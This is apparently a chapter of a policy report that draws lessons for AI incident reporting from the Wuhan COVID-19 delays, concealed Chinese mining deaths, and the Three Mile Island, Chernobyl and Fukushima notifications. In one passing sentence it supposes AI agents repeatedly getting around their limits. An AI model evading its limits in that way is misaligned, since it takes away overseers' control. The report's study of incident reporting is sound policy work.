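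Beijing learned of SARS after about five weeks and of the Wuhan outbreak after four days. It learned of the Wuhan outbreak because someone leaked two notices. Wuhan's health commission had sent them to hospitals on December 30, asking for details of any similar cases and demanding secrecy, and internet users posted them within minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) traces how a news report about the notices reached an American disease-monitoring website. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak from that website and had to ask China to confirm it, though international rules required China to report it unprompted.

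### Why the cases stayed off the network

Hospitals had the software and training to report straight to Beijing. Instead, Wuhan's health commission ordered them to report new cases directly to it and barred them from telling the public, according to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. A New York Times report preserved by News Sniffer describes hospitals deferring to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system because they did not want to pass on bad news. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of China CDC, conceded that the network was "not activated that expeditiously", as quoted in The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020).

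On January 9, staff at Wuhan University's Zhongnan Hospital entered two cases in the network and received a message that the submission had succeeded. The cases then disappeared from the system, which is harder to explain as mere slowness.

A working network would have given Beijing only about three extra days at the start. It would have helped more in the following weeks, when national officials needed to know how fast cases were growing and had to rely on Wuhan's count. The city announced 59 cases on January 5, then gave no update for five days while a political meeting was under way. On January 11 it lowered the total to 41, where it stayed until January 16, through most of a second meeting. Part of the drop came from counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, and Wuhan's hospitals first received a test on January 11. Even so, the reported figures made the epidemic look as if it had stopped.

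Doctors who spoke outside official channels got into trouble. On December 30 Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, shared a photograph of a laboratory report that identified the SARS virus. Her colleague Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, passed it to a private group of former classmates and told them to take precautions. The laboratory had misidentified a close relative of SARS, but the precautions would have been right for either virus. Police announced on January 1 that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and national television broadcast the news the next day. On January 3 police reprimanded Li, who later caught the disease and died of it on February 7, aged 33. Zhang Jixian, who had kept to official channels, was not punished, but her warning did not reach the public either.

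### Concealment, uncertainty and restraint

There was certainly concealment in Wuhan, but it can explain only why Beijing was ignorant for a few days, not the three weeks after that. National experts were in the city from December 31, and Yang points out that by the turn of the year the authorities had access to several genetic sequences of the virus.

Some of the uncertainty was real. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), part of an international review requested by WHO's member states, credits Wuhan's doctors and laboratories with investigating quickly and warns against judging their superiors with hindsight. Nobody knew at first how the disease spread. Many infected people had no symptoms yet, and roughly one in six never developed any. Recent experience was also misleading, since H7N9 had come from live-poultry markets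 and rarely passed between people. Wuhan closed its seafood market on January 1, which would have been a good response to a virus like H7N9.

The case definition then excluded evidence against this theory. On December 30 the investigators defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been exposed to the Huanan Seafood Market, or a family member of someone who had. Zhang Jixian's first three patients had no known link to the market, so they did not qualify. From January 4 the city let only patients with market exposure transfer to the hospital it had set aside for the disease. Looking mainly among people linked to the market made it seem like the only source of infection, while a patient who had caught the virus on a bus could stay in a general ward and infect others. Even so, the Independent Panel notes that a substantial minority of the known patients had not been to the market, and later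 studies could link only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to it. A first definition of an AI incident could also be too narrow, for instance if it covered only failures of the model in which an engineer first noticed the fault.

Uncertainty became a weaker excuse as January went on. On January 3, staff at Zhongnan Hospital identified a SARS-like coronavirus in three members of a family, none of whom had been to the market. On January 13 Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day the head of the National Health Commission, which had taken over the health ministry's role, gave provincial officials a grim assessment in a confidential teleconference, according to Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021). He was Ma Xiaowei, who had vouched for Beijing's 22 SARS cases in 2003. National officials told Hubei to check temperatures at stations and airports and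 to cut down on large gatherings, but they did not tell the public. On January 15 China CDC secretly moved to its own highest response level, and Wuhan said publicly that the risk of sustained human-to-human spread was low. On January 18 a Wuhan neighbourhood of 40,000 households held its annual banquet.

The difference between what officials told each other and what they told the city is the best evidence that restraint in Beijing, as well as in Wuhan, prolonged the delay. China's government rejects this and says it informed WHO immediately. Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, is more favorable to the central authorities than most. He concludes that they generally followed their procedures to good effect, but treats the first reports, by both local and central authorities, as a major exception. The Independent Panel said in its interim findings that both local and national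 health authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said in his defence on national television on January 27 that the infectious disease law did not let the city share information without permission from higher authorities. He had a point, because only national and provincial authorities could then issue warnings or publish data on an outbreak. Huang had listed a very similar rule among the law's loopholes in 2004. Zhou's defence covers the city's silence better than its other conduct, since the rule did not require police to reprimand doctors. He was still mayor in May 2020, by which time the Party had removed the Party secretaries of both the city and the province.

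I think each explanation fits a different part of January. Local officials kept the cases off the network. Honest confusion about the market explains much of the first week's delay, and the case definition prolonged that confusion into a second week. From about January 14, the central government knew enough to warn people but waited six more days.

### What the delay cost, and the speed of what followed

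Once the top leadership acted, the system moved fast. On January 20 Xi Jinping ordered officials to give the epidemic priority, and the National Health Commission put the disease on the official list. At about 2:30 a.m. on January 23, Wuhan announced that it would close at 10 a.m., and an estimated 500,000 people left in the hours between. Provinces across the country declared Level I responses, and Tibet followed on January 29. The government sent 344 medical teams with more than 44,000 health workers to Hubei, and by February 5 Wuhan had turned a convention centre and a sports stadium into hospitals with 2,400 beds.

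These measures worked, but they caused severe hardship for the people under them. A study described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found that cities that began a Level I response before their first confirmed case had 37% fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited. Cities that acted early may have differed in other ways, so the early response may not explain the whole difference.

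The best-known estimate of the measures' national effect comes from a 2020 *Nature* paper by Lai and colleagues, whose model used data on people's movements to simulate the spread of the virus between cities. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* reports their main result, that without any restrictions China would have had 67 times as many cases by February 29. Because this comparison shows little about the value of speed, Lai and colleagues also ran the model with the same measures starting earlier. Starting one week earlier would have cut cases by 66%, and starting three weeks earlier would have cut them by 95%.

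Those numbers hold only if the authorities could have imposed the same measures, and people would have obeyed them as well, with less evidence of danger. On January 2, three weeks before the closure, Wuhan had announced 27 cases and had no test to distribute. I find it hard to imagine any government sealing off a city of 11 million on that basis. Acting one week earlier, on January 16, is more plausible. That was two days after the confidential teleconference, so the 66% is a fair rough guide to what officials could have gained by acting on what they already believed.

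### The health laws of 2025

Changing the reporting rules took more than five years. The health authorities published a draft revision of the Infectious Diseases Law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass it until April 30, 2025. Yang thinks the "zero-Covid" policy contributed to the delay, because its legitimacy depended on celebrating success rather than dwelling on the first weeks of the outbreak. The legislature passed the Public Health Emergency Response Law in September, and it took effect on November 1.

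Several changes match particular failures in Wuhan. Changhao (2025), in *April 2025*, an issue of a newsletter on the Chinese legislature, reviews the revised Infectious Diseases Law article by article. The law now covers outbreaks of unknown origin from the start. Previously, a new disease triggered no response under the law until the authorities officially classified it, which they did for COVID-19 on January 20. Hospitals must report outbreaks of unknown origin through the online network within two hours. The law forbids anyone to interfere with a report and sets penalties for local governments, health departments and hospitals. It also protects anyone who lawfully reports a suspected outbreak from legal liability, even if the report is a false alarm.

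The revision also removes the mayor's defence, because it lets governments down to county level issue warnings, start an emergency response and publish data on infectious diseases. They may also respond to a disease of unknown origin with measures that previously needed a State Council decision.

The emergency law extends much of this to other health emergencies, such as mass poisonings. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) reports that medical institutions have the same two hours to report an actual or potential emergency online. Members of the public must also report, either to the local government or to a disease control centre. Asia Insurance Review notes that the law's immunity for people who report extends to false alarms.

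A two-hour limit speeds up reporting, which was already the quickest step. Zhang Jixian's hospital reported within a day, but 18 days had passed before any doctor recognised that something needed reporting. At the end of 2025, the disease control and health authorities issued rules to address that earlier delay. Hospitals must now track visits to their fever clinics and report unusual changes, and the authorities also monitor online sales of medicines. These signals do not depend on one doctor who remembers SARS, but they will produce far more false alarms than there were in 2013, when the laboratories ran out of capacity.

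The protection for reporters also covers only people who report lawfully, as Zhang Jixian did. Someone who warned friends, as Li Wenliang did, would probably have to rely on the general emergency law, which since 2024 has forbidden only the intentional spreading of false information. Yang judges that China will probably handle the next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak, but that the first uncertain days remain the hardest test, because local officials can still suffer for being candid.

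## Industrial accidents in China: thresholds, quotas and hidden deaths

In December 2019 nobody in Wuhan could know how many people had caught the new virus. After a mine explosion, managers can count the dead, but they have reason to give the authorities a low number, because the reported toll determines how far the news travels, who investigates and how much the company pays.

### Four classes of accident

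The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) sort accidents into four classes, with the same names as the grades in the general emergency system. An accident enters a class if it reaches the threshold for any one of deaths, serious injuries (including acute poisoning) or direct economic loss.

| Class | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss, million yuan | News must reach | Who investigates |
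|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 or more | Central government | State Council, or a department it authorises |
| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 to under 100 | Central government | Province |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 to under 50 | Province | City |
| Common | Up to 2 | Up to 9 | Under 10 | City | County |

Workers at the scene must tell the head of the company at once, and the head has one hour to tell the county's safety regulators. Each level of government has two hours to pass the news to the next level. If everyone takes the full time allowed, news of an explosion that kills ten people reaches the national regulators seven hours after the head of the company hears of it. In an emergency, workers may go straight to the county, and officials may skip a level, as they may under the general emergency law.

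Separate rules from the State Council's work safety agency add a form of direct reporting. A company with three or more deaths must also tell the province within an hour, and one with ten or more may tell the national regulators immediately. These rules also cover serious near misses. But a company that admits to two deaths instead of three has no duty to call the province, so direct reporting fails when a company lies about the toll.

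The first reported toll is provisional. The company's report must include missing people, and the company must update the toll for 30 days (seven for road accidents and fires). If deaths in that period push the accident into a higher class, the higher level of government can start a new investigation. The regulation requires no updates after the period ends, so the company need not add a miner who dies in hospital on the 31st day.

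Pollution and nuclear accidents fall outside the regulation. The Songhua River spill showed that a count of dead workers is also a poor measure of pollution. In November 2005 an explosion at a petrochemical plant in the north-eastern city of Jilin killed fewer than ten people but released benzene and related chemicals into the river. Millions of people lived downstream in Harbin, which drew its water from the Songhua. The city's government first told residents that it was shutting off the supply to maintain the pipes, and mentioned pollution only in a second notice. National environmental officials publicly confirmed the spill ten days after the explosion. Officials upstream had known of the danger for days by then. The people who most needed the warning were not among the casualties and had no part in the reporting chain.

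### Nine deaths or ten

Suppose a roof collapse kills nine miners and leaves a tenth miner in intensive care. This counts as a "relatively serious" accident. It has to be reported only up to the provincial level, and the city investigates. Under the 2007 regulation, a company responsible for the accident is fined between 200,000 and 500,000 yuan. If the head of the company neglected safety duties, he or she is fined 40% of the previous year's income.

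If the tenth miner dies in the second week, the accident is reclassified as "serious". It must then be reported to Beijing, and the province can replace the city's investigation with its own. The company's fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the fine for its head rises to 60% of a year's income. Later versions of the Work Safety Law raised the fines but kept the tiers. The change of investigator may matter more than the larger fines, because a city that investigates a mine in its own territory is partly judging its own inspectors, and a provincial team has less reason to protect them.

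China Labour Bulletin's *Coal mine found to have concealed numerous deaths and accidents* (2013) summarises the State Council investigators' findings on Babao, a state-owned coal mine in Jilin province. A gas explosion there on March 29, 2013 killed 36 miners, but the company reported 28 deaths to avoid the national investigation that 30, the highest threshold, would have triggered. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mine officials 'lied' about blast death toll* gives the official count in the following days as 29, one below the threshold. On April 1 the company sent workers back down to repair the gas leak, despite a government ban on all work in the mine, and a second explosion killed 17 of them. A whistle-blower gave the authorities the true figure on April 5, and the province confirmed it the next day.

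National investigators might have kept those workers out of the mine if the company had reported honestly on March 29, though it had already ignored one ban and could have ignored another. The investigators also learned that Babao had hidden six deaths in five accidents in 2012 and had not reported three gas explosions earlier in 2013.

The fines in force at the time did little to discourage this. In 2011 the State Council's work safety agency set the fine for concealing or falsifying an accident at 2 million yuan. It rose to 3 million if the lie also delayed the rescue, made the accident worse or hampered the investigation, and to 5 million in the worst cases. If we take the lowest fine at each level and assume that the fines add up, an honest report of 36 deaths would have cost the company 2 million yuan, a successful lie 500,000, and an exposed lie 4 million. If *p* is the chance of exposure,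 lying costs 0.5 + 3.5*p* million on average, which is less than 2 million if *p* is below about 43%. For an accident with a single death, which carried a minimum fine of 100,000 yuan, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 5%. A flat penalty for concealment therefore discouraged companies from hiding small accidents much more than large ones.

Mine owners probably worried more about closure than about fines. According to China Labour Bulletin, they often calculate, in collusion with local officials, that paying off the victims' relatives costs less than reporting the accident and risking closure. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to hide an incident if it had to suspend a profitable model whenever the number of victims passed a set threshold, and it would also hold most of the evidence of how many victims there were.

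### Death ceilings

Local officials have their own reasons to prefer a low count. Under a programme that began in 2004, each province received annual limits, known as death ceilings, on accidental deaths in several categories. Exceeding a ceiling hurt the responsible officials' chances of promotion.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, published in 2017 in a journal of the American Economic Association, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported in each category with the matching ceilings. Accidents depend partly on luck, so even provinces that try hard should finish just above their ceilings about as often as just below them. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp drop at the ceiling in every category, with many results just below it and few just above.

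They read this as a sign of manipulation. Better ventilation or stricter inspections would lower deaths in general, leaving some provinces well below their ceilings and others just below. Inspectors can't control safety precisely enough to ensure that a province with a ceiling of 500 deaths ends the year with 498 rather than 503. It is much easier to change the count, for example by leaving out a few deaths.

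Part of the pattern could have an innocent explanation, since a province that neared its limit in November could close its mines until January and save lives for at least a few weeks. But it could hardly close its roads, and the break appears in every category. Fisman and Wang call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because a break in the totals does not show which deaths went missing or who removed them. It also does not show that the ceilings failed to make anyone safer. In an interview with the association, Fisman said that safety inspectors respond to such incentives both by making things safer and by manipulating the measure, and that whoever designs the incentive has to anticipate both.

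Officials also answer for individual accidents, including ones well below the most serious class. A burst of coal and gas at the Goutou mine in Yunnan province killed six people in August 2024 and caused losses of about 10.7 million yuan. Twenty-one civil servants face punishment over the accident (Xinhua, *21 civil servants face punishment over fatal 2024 coal mine accident*, 2026). Officials who expect punishment after an honest report of six deaths have reason to want the mine to report fewer.

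### Inspectors close to the mines

Some officials go further and let companies run dangerous mines. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, asked whether this happens more often when local governments control safety regulation. In their model, a coal company can choose a dangerous method that earns more money, and a local government that colludes with the company allows this. Central regulators are further away and harder to win over.

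China shifted control of its coal mines back and forth between central and local government, which let Jia and Nie test whether death rates changed with it. An earlier version of their paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), uses provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to compare the years 1998–2000, when local governments had more control, with the more centralised years before and after. Death rates in coal mines were higher in the decentralised years.

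Other things changed in those years too, so the correlation does not prove that collusion caused the deaths. But officials who collude with a mine can also help it hide bodies. If they did so more often in the decentralised years, the recorded deaths understate how much worse those years were, which would strengthen the result. The model also predicts fewer deaths where there is more media exposure, because exposure makes collusion riskier for both officials and mines.

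### Hazards that officials already knew about

The four classes apply only once an accident has caused harm, so a mine can be known to be extremely dangerous without reaching any of the thresholds.

On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion in the Liushenyu coal mine in the northern province of Shanxi killed at least 82 people. Four days later, Chen and Woo reported the first investigation's findings for Reuters. The mine kept two sets of plans, one that matched the real tunnels and one for inspectors. It closed off the secret tunnels with fake doors made of wire mesh and plastic sacks, which workers sprayed with mortar to look like rock. When inspectors were on their way, someone above ground warned the miners, who shut the doors and smeared them with coal ash.

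The miners in the secret tunnels were subcontracted workers without location trackers, and the mine did not enter them in its log. On the night of the explosion, the log showed 124 people underground, but there were 247. Rescuers lacked accurate maps and did not know where to look. The mine had also avoided installing gas monitors, although regulators classed it as a high-gas mine. Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China's Coal Sector* (2026) calls the explosion the country's deadliest coal mine gas accident in more than a decade.

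Regulators discovered hidden workings at Liushenyu in 2025 and fined the operator, which carried on. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the county's Party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion and came under investigation soon after it. By July the authorities were also investigating the top mine-safety official in a major coal region for corruption (ABC News, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion*, 2026).

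The central government responded quickly to the explosion. Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026), published the next evening, quotes a State Council team promising a rigorous investigation. If the discovery of secret tunnels in a high-gas mine had drawn even a small part of that attention in 2025, regulators would have had a year to inspect the areas behind the fake doors before the explosion.

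A similar case preceded Liushenyu. An official commentary on the State Council's January 2024 mine safety measures describes a gas explosion at the Baoma coal mine in Inner Mongolia in December 2016. Regulators had already found the mine digging outside its permitted area but did not make sure it stopped, and the explosion happened in the illegal section.

In February 2023 the slope of an open-pit coal mine at Alxa, also in Inner Mongolia, collapsed and killed 53 people. The State Council's investigators blamed an unqualified contractor for cutting the slope too high and too steep, and lax supervision for leaving serious hazards in place for a long time. Their findings appear in the Huainan Emergency Management Bureau's *内蒙古阿拉善新井煤业有限公司露天煤矿“2·22”特别重大坍塌事故* (2024), a case study for officials elsewhere.

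An AI plan triggered only by harm would likewise take no notice if a developer repeatedly found its agents getting around their limits.

### How hidden deaths come to light

Under the 2011 rules, a company that reports the death toll accurately still commits false reporting if it deliberately misstates an accident's time, place, cause or losses. Two county officials in Yunnan were caught doing something similar in 2026.

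At about 2:30 a.m. on May 31, a slope collapsed on a group of people who were illegally digging phosphate in Huize county. Others tried to rescue them, and a second collapse buried three more. Five people died. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reports that the heads of the county's emergency management and natural resources departments agreed to give the time as 4:30. The county government passed this time on to its superiors, and trade press reports such as Pitts (2026) repeated it. But the police had received an emergency call at 2:58.

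A county has two hours to pass on news of an accident, so the two-hour shift could have made a late report look punctual. Huize had no lawful company to make the first report, so that task fell to the county. Investigators from the city of Qujing, one level up, published the true time in October. They also found that a deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year without noticing any illegal mining.

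Single deaths are easier to hide. In July 2023 part of a tunnel collapsed at the Shenjiayao gold mine in Henan province, killing one worker and injuring another. The mine had stopped production for environmental repairs, and the two were on patrol. The company did not report the accident, according to Shanzhou District Government's *三门峡市陕州区申家窑金矿“7·23”片帮冒顶事故调查报告* (2023). In September the city's safety committee received a tip and told the district to check it.

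A similar case in the far western city of Tumxuk took much longer to come out. In July 2021 a man repairing fire sprinklers in a finished factory building fell about 2.5 metres from a mobile scaffold and died in hospital 12 days later. The city's regulators first heard of it in March 2026, when the national emergency ministry sent them a lead, according to the Tumxuk investigation team's *第三师图木舒克市工业园区电子产业标准厂房建设项目“7·18”一般高处坠落瞒报事故调查报告*.

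| Case | What the authorities were not told | What revealed or contradicted it | Time from accident to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babao coal mine, 2013 | At least seven of 36 deaths | Whistle-blower | One week |
| Shenjiayao gold mine, 2023 | One death | Tip-off | About two months |
| Factory building in Tumxuk, 2021 | One death | Lead from the national ministry | Four years and eight months |
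| Illegal mine in Huize, 2026 | The true time of the accident | Record of a police call | Under five months |

In every case, the truth came from a person outside the normal reporting chain or a record that the people hiding the accident did not control. Four cases are too few to establish how long concealment usually lasts, and the table leaves out accidents that were never exposed. It makes sense, though, that the largest accident was exposed soonest, because more people know about 36 deaths than about one, and any of them can talk.

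### Fewer deaths, and stronger checks

Recorded deaths in Chinese coal mines have fallen a great deal from several thousand a year in the early 2000s. China Labour Bulletin gives the official totals as 1,973 in 2011 and 1,384 in 2012, a drop of 30%, but calls unreported deaths and accidents "still commonplace". The six deaths hidden at Babao should have been counted in the 2012 total.

If mines hid the same share of deaths every year, the totals would be too low but the downward trend in reported deaths would still be correct. Concealment could create a false decline only if it became more common, which the death ceilings may have encouraged for a time.

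The best evidence of a real improvement comes from the largest accidents, because they are the hardest to hide. Between the Baoma explosion in December 2016 and the Alxa collapse in February 2023, China recorded no coal mine accident with 30 or more deaths. Mines are unlikely to have kept several disasters of that size secret for six years, since the cover-up at Babao lasted only a week. A mine could still have reported 29 deaths instead of 31, so the number of especially serious accidents is a little less reliable than the absence of very large ones. The trend for accidents with one or two deaths is much more doubtful.

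According to the commentary on the 2024 measures, mines had 31% of the country's serious and especially serious work accidents in 2023, breaking a downward trend that had lasted since 2008. It attributes this to high coal prices and pressure to produce more. It also reports that companies spend heavily on concealing accidents because they fear closure and punishment, that some local regulators have financial ties to the mines, and that in a few places officials have organised the cover-up themselves.

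The government has several ways to catch mines that falsify their records. Regulators compare a mine's declared output with figures that are harder to fake together, such as its use of electricity and explosives, the gas it gives off and the water it pumps out. A mine that claims to work two coal faces but uses enough power for four would look suspicious. Mines must also identify each person who goes underground and track their movements. This might have exposed the false log at Liushenyu if the operator had not kept the unlogged miners out of the tracking system.

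When officials discover that someone has hidden an accident, a higher level of government investigates it than its class requires. At least on paper, a company that understates its death toll to avoid a provincial investigation may therefore trigger one.

Under the 2007 regulation, officials who report late, falsely or not at all face disciplinary sanctions even if the failure caused no further harm. The relevant criminal law article, quoted in the State Council's emergency ministry's accident statistics rules of December 2023, applies only if silence or a false report delayed the rescue. People with a duty to report can then go to prison for up to three years, or for three to seven in especially serious circumstances. Someone who hides the death of a worker who died instantly may therefore escape prosecution under that article.

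The authorities also rely on tips from the public. Many leads about secret coal faces come from informants and internet monitoring, though according to the commentary, some places publicise their hotlines badly and pay rewards late. In June 2026, three weeks after the Liushenyu explosion, Shanxi issued rules offering rewards for reports from mine employees and from the parents, spouses and children of people killed. When companies pay for silence, they often pay the families, so a reward has to compete with that payment.

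Publishing investigation reports helps informants see whether their tips had any effect. The Work Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (2021) requires the authorities to disclose these reports, but compliance has evidently been uneven. GMT8 Press's *Strictly prohibit the public release of production safety accident investigation reports* (2026), despite its garbled title, covers a press conference at which the emergency ministry told local authorities not to withdraw reports a few days after publishing them.

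Some of the new rules work against each other. Since 2024 a mine must stop production after any fatal accident. After one with three or more deaths, it must also automate its operations and pass a provincial inspection before it can apply to reopen. Both rules are sensible safety measures, but they also give mines a stronger reason to hide the first death in an accident, and the third.

Investigating small accidents at a higher level, even when the company has been honest, can make the thresholds matter less. When a falling rock killed one miner near Fushun, in the north-east, in April 2026, the county would normally have investigated. Fushun Municipal Government's *抚顺清原锦宇隆矿业有限公司“4·13”一般冒顶片帮事故调查报告* shows that the province and city had the city do it instead. A company that expects this gains less by reporting two deaths instead of three, since the city will investigate either way, but it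 can still gain by not reporting the accident at all.

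## Nuclear emergencies: when the plant operator is the first to know

A mine owner can hide an accident because few outsiders see into the mine. The operator of a nuclear power station is in a similar position, because radiation is invisible and most of the instruments that measure it are inside the plant. The three best-known nuclear power station accidents happened in the US, the Soviet Union and Japan, so they offer a rough test of whether late reporting is unique to China's political system. They also resemble AI incidents more closely than epidemics do, because a single technical organisation holds nearly all the evidence.

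### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to drain from the reactor. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The plant declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m., almost three and a half hours after the valve stuck.

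The operators did not know what was happening during those hours, so they were not concealing anything. The same type of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there noticed in time, but nobody used their near miss to warn Three Mile Island.

About 56 hours after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. In June 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a formal review of emergency planning. Draft thresholds for declaring an emergency followed in September, and in 1980 new rules made a plant's licence depend on workable emergency plans, including those of the surrounding state and local governments.

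### Four classes and the readings behind them

US nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or other observable conditions that require the operator to declare a particular class. The operator agrees on the first list with state and local authorities, and the NRC must approve it.

Many action levels depend on three barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the pipes and vessels that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The table below gives the general meaning of each class, as explained in the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*, and the thresholds for Unit 1 of Arkansas Nuclear One. The thresholds come from *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure Revision* (2022), a manual by the plant's operator, Entergy.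 The last column gives readings in roentgens per hour, a measure of radiation, from a monitor inside the containment building.

| Class | Meaning | Barriers | Monitor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No threat to the public, but staff and agencies should pay closer attention | No barrier need be at risk | Other triggers apply |
| Alert | No threat to the public, but the plant staffs its emergency centres as a precaution | Cladding or cooling system lost or threatened | Above 40 |
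| Site area emergency | Functions needed to limit an accident have failed or probably will | Any two lost or threatened | Above 750 |
| General emergency | The public is at risk and will probably need protection | Two lost, and the third lost or threatened | Above 10,000 |

Engineers can calculate that the monitor would read about 750 if all the cooling water escaped into the building after about 1.5% of the cladding had failed. An operator who sees that reading does not have to estimate how many people might fall ill.

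Suppose a pipe breaks at Unit 1. At 1 p.m. the monitor passes 40 and the plant declares an alert. At 1:30 it passes 750, which makes the event a site area emergency, and the surrounding counties may close schools and parks as a precaution. At 2 p.m. it passes 10,000.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the plant to be able to declare a general emergency within 15 minutes of the reading, so by 2:15. The plant then has 15 minutes to notify the state and the counties. It must notify the NRC as soon as possible, and no later than an hour after the declaration. The people who would run an evacuation are therefore told first, whereas in China's accident system reports move up through each level of government in turn.

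The notification at 2:30 must also contain a recommendation. NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, guidance that the regulator wrote with the federal emergency agency, sets out the standard one:

- everyone within two miles leaves;
- people up to five miles downwind stay indoors;
- the rest of the ten-mile planning zone follows the news and prepares to leave.

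If the danger persists, the plant waits until 90% of the people in the inner circle should have left, based on an advance estimate of travel times, and then recommends evacuating the area two to five miles downwind. If the containment has already failed and the core is melting, evacuation may put people on the road just as the radioactive cloud passes. In that case, the guidance recommends evacuating the inner circle immediately only if 90% of residents can get out within two hours. Otherwise, it recommends sheltering.

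The plant makes a recommendation, and state and local officials decide. The officials and the plant have settled most of the questions beforehand, such as how long it takes to put traffic police in place. The plant must not delay its recommendation in order to consult them. Sirens and broadcasts should then reach the ten-mile zone within about 15 minutes. If officials decide at once, residents could know by about 2:45, 45 minutes after the reading.

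Several smaller rules discourage delay. Operators may not use the first 15 minutes as a "grace period" to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. A second person should check the classification unless this would break the time limit. Under Entergy's manual, staff should not wait for a condition to last its full qualifying time if they can see that it will. The emergency director may declare a barrier lost on judgement alone, and should consider treating a barrier as threatened if nobody can monitor it.

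The deadlines leave a gap because some thresholds require a laboratory to analyse the cooling water, which may take several hours, and the 15 minutes start only when the result is available. Entergy's manual therefore treats the water sample as a backup to faster indicators.

### Chernobyl and the duty to tell other countries

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. Most of the radiation meters available to staff could read no higher than 3.6 roentgens per hour. Managers reported that limit to their superiors as a measurement, although the true level was far higher in many places. They also said the reactor was intact. Residents of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, spent that Saturday outdoors as usual. Their evacuation began about 36 hours after the explosion.

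Other countries learned of the accident by chance. On the morning of April 28, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a checkpoint in Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own, but once they had ruled that out, the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at about 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion. As in the Chinese mine cases, the decisive evidence came from a record that was outside the control of the people who kept silent.

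Governments responded quickly by the standards of treaties. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which took effect a month later. A state must notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and several other uses of radioactive material. It applies even before anything has escaped, if a release is likely and may cross a border and matter for another country's safety.

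The first notice gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, how the accident is likely to develop, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect people. It must also send updates as the situation changes.

The convention leaves the state that has had the accident to judge whether a release could matter abroad, and names no instrument reading that would settle the question. The state must notify "forthwith", but the text sets no deadline in hours. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional. The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect a plant after a suspected accident and sets no penalty for failing to notify. When it joins, a state may also opt out of having disputes settled by arbitration and by the International Court of Justice.

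The convention would still have made the Soviet silence a clear breach, and it requires each country to name a contact point available around the clock. But a government that wanted to wait could say it was still assessing the release. Countries downwind are better protected by their own radiation monitors, which would detect a large release even if nobody reported it. Few AI incidents would leave such a trace in another country.

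### Fukushima: a fast report and a slow declaration

Late reporting also happened in a democracy with a free press and a private operator. In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records at three power stations in the late 1980s and the 1990s, sometimes to hide cracks in reactor parts. An engineer who had inspected the reactors for a contractor had alerted the regulator in 2000. The regulator took two years to act and gave the engineer's name to TEPCO.

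One of the three stations was Fukushima Daiichi. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded its generators and left most of its reactors without power for cooling. The operator behaved very differently that afternoon than it had in the inspection scandal.

| Time, March 11 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 p.m. | Earthquake; the running reactors shut down automatically |
| About 3:37 p.m. | Tsunami begins to cut off the station's power |
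| 3:42 p.m. | TEPCO sends its first legal notification, for loss of power |
| 3:59 p.m. | The regulator's message reaches the government's Nuclear Safety Commission |
| 4:36 p.m. | Prime minister's office sets up a nuclear response office |
| 4:45 p.m. | TEPCO reports that it cannot confirm emergency cooling, which meets the legal test for a nuclear emergency |
| 7:03 p.m. | Prime minister declares a nuclear emergency |
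| 9:23 p.m. | Prime minister orders people within three kilometres to leave |

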